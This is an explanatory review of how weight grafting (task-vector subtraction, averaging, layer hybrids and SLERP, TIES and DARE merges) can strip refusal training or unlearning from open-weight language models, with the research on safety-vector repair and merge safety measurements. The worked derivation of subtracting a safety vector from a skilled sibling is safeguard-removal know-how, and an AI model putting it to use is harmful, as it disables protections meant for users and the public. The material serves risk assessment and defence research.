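# Grafting weights from unprotected models onto safeguarded open-weight models

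## Open-weight models, their safeguards, and what a weight graft is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that much of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but not the training data or code. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b,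 an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Filters outside an open-weight model offer little protection, since whoever runs the model can switch them off. Developers therefore try to build protection into the weights. From here on, "safeguard" means a change to the weights meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or lack hazardous knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The best-known way to remove them is further training on harmful examples.

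A weight graft combines the weights of a safeguarded model with those of a related model that lacks the safeguard, without training the safeguarded model further. The weights can be combined by arithmetic, by averaging or by exchanging layers. Casper and colleagues list model merging, which means combining the weights of several models into one, among the interventions known to impair a model's safety. They add that researchers had not yet studied merging adversarially alongside training methods designed to resist tampering.

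### How one base model becomes a family

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Training produces many checkpoints, and developers publish some of them. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, and the checkpoint at the end of it is the base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means they train it further on much smaller and more selective data. Two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model are siblings.

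Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the pattern unusually well because its makers released every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), then on 100 billion more chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on long documents. Three lines descend from it: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning (training by reward) directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of thirteen checkpoints from this family, reports that the first Instruct checkpoint started from an early Think checkpoint, not from the base model. The difference between two checkpoints' weights therefore depends on which ancestor is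 subtracted. Subtracting the base model from that Instruct checkpoint leaves the changes from both reasoning and instruction training, while subtracting the early Think checkpoint leaves only those from the later stage.

Some developers don't release the base model, and Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even so, related models are usually plentiful. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, traces 146 derivatives to a single IBM language model. Of that model's eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantizations, which are copies stored at lower numerical precision, so the number of relatives overstates their variety.

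Shared ancestry between models can be measured from their weights. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) defines a distance between models that uses only their weights and runs from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved a model by 0.018. Ritch also followed two pretraining runs of a small research model, Pythia-410M, which began at distance zero and trained on nearly identical text. They were 0.38 apart after 512 steps, 1.46 apart after 4,000, and 1.55 apart at the end. Two models are therefore close by this measure if they share a stretch of pretraining, but not merely because they share an architecture and data. The distance tracks ancestry and does not show whether a combination of two models would work.

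### Refusal training and unlearning

In refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights so that refusal becomes the more likely reply. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a limited set of examples has a broad effect because the model treats harmful prompts as similar to one another, so a training step that makes it more likely to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the others. The same mechanism makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the early and middle phases of the training analysed in the paper, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

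Training a model to refuse does not require removing what it knows. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, compared base checkpoints with later ones and found that alignment training increased refusals on sensitive questions without lowering accuracy on the questions the models still answered. The average score on the most sensitive questions rose from 0.476 for base models to 0.658 for the final checkpoints, which the study describes as "gating rather than erasure". Some of that rise may have other causes, because a model that declines the questions it finds hardest will look more accurate on the rest, and later training also improves question answering in general. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal training erases knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier conclusion by Jain and colleagues that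 fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model.

Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. It is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, so that somebody who strips away the refusals finds little underneath. How far a method gets is a matter of degree, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels:

- behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompting although the knowledge may persist in the weights;
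- a weakening of the knowledge in the model's internal representations;
- true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material.

The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the level of behavioural suppression and regards true forgetting in large language models as an open problem.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) looked for an unlearning method that a developer could apply after an evaluation had flagged a dangerous capability, that would survive attacks on the weights, and that would preserve related skills. They tested methods on harmless stand-ins (geography, film directors and the programming language Perl) in public models of up to 8 billion parameters, and none met all three requirements. Some models that refused a direct question still picked the correct answer from a list. When edits were gentle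 enough to spare other skills, fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Hazardous knowledge in much larger models might behave differently, but Proud and Fram conclude that the safety case for an open-weight release cannot currently rest on unlearning alone.

To undo refusal training, a graft has to supply only a tendency to answer, which a base model or a sibling without that training already has. Undoing unlearning requires the knowledge itself, or whatever parts of the network gave access to it, and the obvious source is the checkpoint from just before the unlearning began. O'Brien and colleagues study a third approach, filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data. A model trained this way has no earlier checkpoint that contained the knowledge, and an unfiltered model pretrained separately would not be its sibling.

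### What the weights do inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and only a little of their anatomy matters here. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a stack of blocks, usually called layers, between a step that turns each token into a list of numbers and a step that turns the final list into a prediction. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces what it receives. Each reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. If x is the residual stream, one layer performs

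x → x + Attention(x), and then x → x + MLP(x).

Since every layer adds to the same stream, a layer from one model can replace the corresponding layer in another model of the same shape. The dimensions will match, but the layer may not work in its new position, because the stream has no fixed coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately pretrained models to use the same coordinates, and if they don't, the neighbouring layers could not use the output of a layer moved from one to the other.

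Swapping two hidden units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, also leaves the network's computation unchanged. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), gives (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each. Averaging two separately trained networks therefore tends to mix units that do unrelated jobs, and the result usually performs badly even when both originals were good. Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint avoid this problem because pretraining has already given each unit its role, and fine-tuning generally changes the weights too little to alter that role.

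### Three ways of combining weights

The symbol θ denotes all the weights of a checkpoint as one list of numbers. The protected model is the safeguarded checkpoint that receives weights, and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies them. There are three basic kinds of graft.

**Adding or subtracting a task vector.** Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector τ as the element-by-element difference between a fine-tuned checkpoint and the checkpoint it started from. One can then apply it to any model with the same architecture:

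θ' = θ + λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the change, and a negative λ subtracts τ. Adding τ at full strength to the original checkpoint reproduces the fine-tuned one, so the useful cases involve other strengths or other recipient models. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely declined. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, which shows that the reduction came from the vector's direction rather than its size. This experiment made a model safer, but someone could just as easily use subtraction to remove safety training if it makes up most of the difference between two checkpoints.

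**Averaging.** Given two checkpoints θ₁ and θ₂, the average is

θ' = (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

with λ between 0 and 1. Rearranged, this is θ₁ + λ(θ₂ − θ₁): the first checkpoint moved part of the way towards the second. Averaging a protected model with a donor thus dilutes whatever separates them, the safeguard included, along with any useful skill that only one of them has. (More elaborate merging algorithms choose which differences to keep.) The operation is a routine one. Ettinger and colleagues ran the middle stage of training for their larger Olmo 3 model twice in parallel and merged the results, and Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, estimates that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on a prominent public leaderboard.

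**Building a hybrid.** Here the maker takes some layers whole from each checkpoint. For layer ℓ,

θ'^(ℓ) = (1−m_ℓ)θ₁^(ℓ) + m_ℓθ₂^(ℓ), where m_ℓ is either 0 or 1.

This is averaging with λ set to either 0 or 1 for each layer. The transplanted pieces can also be smaller than a layer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares transplants of attention weights, MLP weights and runs of adjacent layers between aligned models and their bases to find which parameters are responsible for refusal. Activation stitching is closely related to the hybrid, but it leaves both models' weights unchanged and feeds the intermediate results of one model into the later layers of the other.

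### Who makes a graft, and what it gives them

The attacker has the weights of the protected model and at least one related donor, and does no training on the protected model. The attacker may test several values of λ and keep the best, since this requires no training. Someone else may well have trained the donor; Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A planted donor, which an attacker prepares to harm an unwitting person who merges it, is a different danger and belongs with the backdoors and other supply-chain risks that Casper and colleagues also describe.

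According to Crisostomi, users can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a GPU, and with less expertise than fine-tuning requires. The largest models are harder to use because someone still has to run the merged model, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But they also point out that the people who remove a safeguard need not be the people who use the resulting model, since one competent team can publish its version for everyone else to download. They include merging among the modifications that a developer's worst-case analysis has to cover before release, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on safeguards outside the weights.

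The two sets of weights in a graft usually fit together because both models were trained from the same base model. How recent that common ancestor must be, and how much later training the fit survives, has to be measured in each case.

The other is what the combined model offers that the donor alone did not. Tse and colleagues apply a similar test to whole releases under the name of marginal risk, which holds that a model adds little danger if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to grafts. Anyone who has downloaded a base model that never learned to refuse gains nothing from a graft that only recovers its behaviour. They do gain something if the protected model reasons better, follows instructions more reliably or knows things that the donor does not, and if those advantages survive the combination. An experiment that compares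 the graft only with the protected model can show that the safeguard failed. Showing whether the graft improves on the donor also requires the donor's own scores on harmful requests and ordinary tasks.

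## Adding and subtracting a safety vector

A safety vector is the task vector obtained by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained counterpart. Researchers have mostly used safety vectors for repair, adding one to a model whose refusals have weakened. Subtracting the vector can instead remove a safeguard. Both uses build on the work of Ilharco and colleagues, who measured how well adding and subtracting task vectors works.

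### The experiments behind task arithmetic

For addition they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned separate copies on eight tasks, such as classifying satellite images and traffic signs, and added the resulting vectors to the original model. A score of 100% meant that the combined model matched each fine-tuned copy on that copy's task. Adding two vectors gave 98.9% on average, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the 91.2% with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight tasks together. It also cautions that a curve in the original paper rises as more vectors are added only because the average covers all eight tasks, including those whose vectors are still missing. With the set of tasks held fixed, the loss in performance grows as more vectors are added.

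Subtraction worked too. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting a task's vector cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%, so the small general loss may come merely from disturbing the weights.

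The GPT-2 experiment on toxic text also compared subtraction with other remedies. The fine-tuned model that supplied the vector wrote toxic text 57% of the time. After subtraction, 0.8% of outputs were toxic, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both counts, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the unwanted examples, eliminated toxic outputs but destroyed the model, pushing perplexity above ten billion. Subtraction has since become a recognised way of building a safeguard. *SoK*, a review of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists it among the methods that aim to remove knowledge rather than suppress it.

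The result for GPT-2 does not carry over cleanly to a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the exercise on Llama-2-7B and found that subtracting a plain toxicity vector could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. A task vector records everything that a training run changed, including some changes that have little to do with the task, and the toxicity vector shared components with vectors for unrelated tasks. The researchers filtered out those components using seven other checkpoints, fine-tuned on material such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting the filtered vector reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on other tasks.

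### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed to put them back by addition, in a method they called RESTA. They treat the fine-tuned model as the aligned model plus a wanted change and an unwanted one:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + skill update − λδ

δ is the safety vector and λ is the amount of safety lost. Adding γδ leaves a shortfall of (λ − γ)δ, which is zero if γ equals λ.

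δ is hard to obtain. Subtracting a base model from its chat model gives a difference that usually mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, because alignment training usually teaches both. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) also points out that the checkpoint from before alignment is not always public. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the aligned model on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers, which removed its refusals while leaving most of its usefulness, and subtracted the result from the aligned original. The fine-tuned model stands in for a checkpoint that never existed, one with all of the helpfulness training and none of the safety training.

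RESTA was tested on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on mathematics. Each version was trained once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power and trains small add-on matrices. GPT-4 judged the answers to 550 harmful questions. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of them. Full fine-tuning raised the average to 22.2%, and adding the safety vector reduced it to 4.7%. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average to 33.6%, and the safety vector reduced it to 13.2%.

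The vector was derived using questions from this same set of 550, so three outside question sets are a fairer test. On those, adding the vector reduced the share of harmful answers from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned models and from 18.6% to 5.1% in the LoRA models. Task performance fell by an average of 0.47% in the fully fine-tuned models and 2.41% in the LoRA models. For each training method, a single vector derived from the original model worked on all five models fine-tuned from it, even though each had learned something different.

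### Using less of the vector

RESTA did worse in later tests on newer models. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. RESTA restored many refusals but lowered the model's accuracy from 63% to 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy only from 68% to 63%.

Their explanation is that a safety vector also contains changes that suppress general ability. To show this directly, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%. But its score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and from 81.7 to 35.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

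LSSF keeps only part of the safety vector. The method runs harmful questions with refusals through the aligned model, records each layer's outputs, and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation. It then projects the vector onto these directions. Adding the projected vector to the original Llama model again gave a refusal rate of 98%, this time with BBH at 68.5 and IFEval at 81.9. On the Llama model fine-tuned for Yahoo Answers, LSSF raised refusals to at least 99% on three sets of harmful questions and left accuracy at 64%.

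*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) selects by layer instead. For each layer, it uses the difference in weights between the chat model and its base as a rough guide to the safe direction, and measures how far the fine-tuning update departs from it. Where the departure is large, it merges the layer's update with the corresponding one from a model trained on safe responses. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights. The difference between the chat model and its base reflects helpfulness as well as safety, as Bhardwaj and colleagues warned, but *SafeMERGE* uses it only to choose which layers to merge.

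They tried this on four models fine-tuned with LoRA for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The table gives three of the eight combinations. Each cell shows two percentages, task accuracy and then the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
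| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

In these runs RESTA returned each model nearly to its starting accuracy, so restoring the refusals removed most of the new skill. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured losses of only a few per cent. Both later teams ran RESTA as a baseline for their own method, and researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as they could. Still, both teams found heavy losses, and on different tasks, so the original figures probably understate the losses RESTA causes.

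The newest repairs transfer even less from the aligned model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) transfers only a refusal direction from the aligned model into the weights of the fine-tuned one. A refusal direction is a single direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing.

Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights. In the LSSF study, Zhou and colleagues conclude that it lies in a small subspace isolated from general ability. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the dominant directions of weight updates from helpful and harmful fine-tuning and found that they overlap strongly. It concluded that any attempt to filter out the safety-relevant part would also suppress ordinary learning. LSSF derives its directions from layer outputs on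 harmful prompts, whereas the 2025 study derived them from the weight updates themselves. LSSF's results show that a projection can isolate safety well enough to repair a model successfully on several tasks, but they do not establish that safety has its own subspace.

### Reversing the sign

Let A be the checkpoint without safety training and S the safety-trained one, so that the safety vector is v = S − A. Suppose first that the protected model is S itself. Then

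S − v = S − (S − A) = A.

Subtracting all of v gives back the donor, A, which anyone doing the subtraction already had because they needed it to compute v. Subtracting only a fraction of v gives an ordinary average of the two checkpoints, which belongs with the merges in the next section.

The operation becomes useful only if the protected model has since gained something. Let P = S + s, where s is the change from later training in some skill. Then

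P − v = A + s.

This is a new model. If the arithmetic carries over to behaviour, it has the skill that A lacked and lacks the safeguard that P had. The same weights result from adding s to A, so stripping the safeguard from the skilled model and giving the skill to the unprotected one are a single calculation. (Reusing an update on a new release works on the same principle.)

An example with two weights is enough to show the idea and its weak point. In this example, safety training lowers the second weight and skill training raises the first. In the right-hand column, skill training also raises the second weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

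| Checkpoint | Skill moves the first weight only | Skill moves both weights |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training (A) | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Safety-trained (S) | (1.0, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.4) |
| Protected, with the added skill (P) | (1.8, 0.4) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| P after subtracting v = (0, −0.6) | (1.8, 1.0) | (1.8, 1.2) |

In the middle column, the outcome looks perfect because the first weight keeps its skilled value and the second returns to its value before safety training. In the right-hand column, the second weight ends at 1.2, a value it had in none of the three checkpoints. The result is still exactly A + s, but we can't tell from the weights alone whether the extra 0.2 is part of the skill or erosion of the safeguard, which is how RESTA models the damage from fine-tuning. The extra 0.2 should stay if it is part of the skill, but if it is erosion, subtracting the whole vector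 overshoots.

Separating the two updates therefore first requires a safety vector obtained independently of the skill. If the developer has published only A and P, the visible difference in the right-hand column is (0.8, −0.4). Those numbers don't show that the −0.4 combines −0.6 from safety training and +0.2 from the skill, and subtracting the whole difference from P gives back A.

It also requires that the skill still work after the weights move by v, and it may not, even in the middle column. Suppose the network multiplies the two weights together, as successive layers in effect do. The skill was learned with a product of 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. Subtracting v changes the product to 1.8, even though the two updates changed different weights.

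Ilharco and colleagues observed that task vectors for different tasks are usually nearly orthogonal (at right angles) and speculated that this is why they interfere so little when added. In the example, the safety and skill updates are orthogonal in the middle column and have a cosine of about −0.24 in the right-hand column. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that the original experiments never tested orthogonality as a condition for clean addition. The product above shows why orthogonality alone cannot guarantee clean addition in general.

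The choice of A also matters. If A is the base model, subtracting v removes the instruction training too, and would probably leave a skilled model that no longer behaves much like an assistant. If the developer publishes a checkpoint from just before a dedicated safety stage, using it as A gives a much cleaner vector. A can also be a version of S that somebody has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the RESTA vector from such a version, and needed only a hundred questions and answers to train it. Anyone able to do that could train P directly about as easily, so subtraction would mainly help people who download somebody else's unprotected version and do no training themselves.

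### Evidence on subtraction and its costs

Song and Zheng state in their survey that subtracting the alignment vector from a safety-trained model can recover an unaligned variant, citing Ilharco and colleagues. This is true by definition for the checkpoint the vector came from, but the citation does not support it for a sibling model that has been trained further. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted vectors for toxic text and image tasks, but not for refusal training.

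There appears to be no published measurement of the effect of subtracting a safety vector from a further-trained sibling model. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) comes close, since it computes an alignment vector and studies aligned models merged with new skills, but its adversary only sends prompts to a merged model that a well-meaning practitioner built. The claim that subtraction would remove the safeguard and keep the skill is therefore an inference from the arithmetic.

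Ilharco and colleagues' tests of task analogies help in judging this inference, because task analogies have the same form as P + (A − S). They add the difference between two models to a model for another task. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues took a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between vectors from unlabelled Yelp and Amazon text. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9% with the smallest model, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews, and from 95.0% to 95.1% with the largest. The analogy improved accuracy, but the two tasks were very similar and there was little room for improvement.

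The closest test on refusals tried to strengthen them. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, computed the harm vector (−v in the notation above) and subtracted it from three models specialised in mathematics or code. The success rate of harmful requests from AdvBench fell from 79.6% to 50.8% in WizardMath, from 56.7% to 36.0% in LlamaMath and from 92.2% to 59.8% in the code model. A vector computed on one model therefore changed refusals in related models with different training, though all three remained far from safe.

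Subtracting the same plain vector from the aligned models themselves made harmful requests succeed slightly more often, from 19.8% to 21.7% for Llama 2 and from 61.0% to 63.1% for Mistral. Only a trimmed version, which kept the largest entries and set the rest to zero, made those models safer. Refusal evidently does not grow in proportion to how far the weights move along the vector. Removing a safeguard may be easier, because subtracting v from S leads back to a checkpoint that is known to work, whereas Hazra and colleagues were moving an aligned model to weights that no training run had reached. A further-trained sibling lies between these cases, and closer to the easier one if its later training was light. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning with larger learning rates (bigger steps in training) hurt the combined models more than the individual ones.

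The evidence that these methods reduce general ability also comes from protective uses. Hazra and colleagues altered only a tenth of the weights because scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell significantly as that share grew. Their complete method, which also adjusts the model's activations, lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 0.469 to 0.456 and WizardMath's score on GSM8K from 0.820 to 0.810. Song and Zheng warn that aggressive subtraction frequently damages fluency and task performance, again citing Ilharco and colleagues, although perplexity in the GPT-2 experiment rose by only half a point. The failed attempt to remove toxicity from Llama-2-7B better supports the warning.

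Reversing the sign of these figures does not show how removing a safeguard would affect a model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that safety vectors suppress general ability, which suggests that subtracting one might even improve a model in some respects. But a skill learned after safety training was fitted to the weights as they then stood, so moving them in either direction can break it. In the SafeMERGE comparison, adding the vector lowered Qwen-2.5's GSM8K score by about 21 points; nobody has reported the effect of subtracting it.

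## Merging an aligned model with a less aligned one

Merging mixes the weights of the protected model with those of a model that refuses less often. Unlike subtracting a safety vector, it does not require anyone to isolate the vector first. Some merges turned out less safe than either parent, and others refused almost as reliably as the safer one, whereas simple dilution of the safeguard would put an equal mix about halfway between its parents in safety.

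Most people who make such merges mean no harm. They want to add a specialist model's knowledge of medicine or mathematics to a general assistant, and the specialist model happens to refuse less. An attacker merges the weights in the same way but chooses the donor model because it refuses less.

### What SLERP, TIES and DARE do

Plain averaging multiplies two checkpoints by 1−λ and λ and adds the results. SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, uses different multipliers. It treats each block of weights as an arrow, finds the angle φ between the two arrows, and follows the arc between them instead of the straight line:

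θ' = [sin((1−λ)φ) / sin φ] θ₁ + [sin(λφ) / sin φ] θ₂

SLERP came to merging from image generation. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) proposed it for moving between two inputs of an image generator, because the straight line between them runs through regions that training almost never covers. In merging, *SimMerge* (2026) explains, following an arc instead of a straight line keeps the merged weights about as large as the originals. If the two checkpoints' weight vectors were at right angles, an equal mix would multiply each by 0.71 instead of the 0.5 used in simple averaging. But checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model are nearly parallel, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little, and at small angles the multipliers approach those of simple averaging, 1−λ and λ. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a widely used merging toolkit, accordingly calls SLERP an extension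 of simple averaging.

TIES and DARE work on task vectors instead of whole checkpoints. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, started from two faults of averaging. A change that matters to one model loses strength when the other model hardly changed the same weight, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector to its largest entries and set the rest to zero. In their tests, the largest fifth of the entries performed about as well as the full vector.
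2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and adopt the sign with the greater total.
3. Average only the changes that carry this sign, ignoring zeros.

In a made-up example of the effect, one task vector is much longer than the other, and trimming keeps three of the four entries in each.

| Change to | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
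| Short task vector | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Long task vector | −0.80 | +0.90 | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Plain average | −0.30 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.375 |
| TIES | −0.80 | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.70 |

At weight 1, the two vectors' entries have opposite signs and the long vector's is larger in magnitude, so TIES discards the short vector's change. The plain average kept half of it. This bias towards large changes comes from the choice of sign. Trimming does not favour the long vector, because TIES ranks each entry only against others in the same vector. At weight 3, trimming removes the long vector's entry, so the merge keeps the short vector's change at full strength.

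DARE thins out a task vector at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divided the surviving entries by 1−p. An entry of size d therefore has the expected value

(1−p) × d/(1−p) + p × 0 = d,

so on average each layer's output stays where it was. They could drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% already did noticeable harm. The method also needs small changes to begin with, and failed on models that had drifted further from their base through continued pretraining. Since the dropping is random, DARE does not favour large changes. The popular combination DARE-TIES does, because after thinning the vectors it chooses signs as TIES does.

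### Task vectors of unequal length

*DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for why the lengths of task vectors matter. Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular, as task vectors for different skills roughly are, and let r be the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer. Their sum then has a cosine of 1/√(1+r²) with the longer vector and r/√(1+r²) with the shorter. If one is 4.5 times as long as the other, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.22, so the sum points in almost the same direction as the longer vector. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the merged model behaves like the parent with the longer task vector and loses the other parent's skill.

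The geometry doesn't fully support this inference. An equal average contains half of each vector regardless of length, so it dilutes both equally. The shorter vector may still fail to have its effect because the longer one disturbs the model much more. TIES puts the shorter vector at a further disadvantage because, where the signs conflict, it deletes the smaller change, which is usually the shorter vector's.

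Their experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned two image models on eight tasks, then retrained one task at a time with a learning rate ten times higher, which made that task's vector five to seven times longer. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with plain addition of the vectors and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES, about twice the loss. The pattern was the same in the larger model. TIES outperformed plain addition only when the vectors were of similar length. *Task Alignment* (2026), another study of vision models, found that unequal lengths bias the average towards the longest vectors. It suggests shrinking every vector to the length of the shortest before averaging.

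The mismatch can be large in language models. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The supervised vectors were far longer in every layer, and both TIES and DARE merged the two kinds poorly. The paper warns against treating the shorter vector as less important, and the same caution applies to safeguards. If a developer adds refusals in a light final stage of training, a heavily fine-tuned donor could easily have the longer vector, and a merge that favours large changes would tend to overwrite the safeguard. After very extensive refusal training, the safeguard would have the advantage. Of the two main studies of merging and safety, one found safety losses and the other found that safety survived, but vector length explains only part of the difference.

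### The first measurements

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) say in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that they were the first to evaluate the alignment of merged models. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails30K, a public dataset, and scored it by the percentage of its replies that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged safe.

The experiment used two pairs of models, each merging an aligned model with a less aligned specialist. The first pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general assistant that scored 91.5, and MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics specialist that scored 64.8. The second was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 97.9, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical specialist that scored 48.3. Both specialists were ordinary published models with weak refusals, and nobody had removed their safeguards for the experiment.

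Merging models requires choosing how much each parent contributes. Hammoud and colleagues did this in three ways. First, they searched a grid of settings by hand and kept the one with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. Second, they ran an automated evolutionary search, guided by questions in that field that the models had written. Third, they repeated the automated search with a second set of examples, in which unsafe questions received refusals.

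| Pair and method | Hand search | Automated, field only | Automated, with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |

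Every merge was less safe than its aligned parent. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", describes the Mistral merges better than the Llama merges. The Llama merges stayed much closer in safety to their aligned parent, even though the Llama specialist was less safe than the Mistral one.

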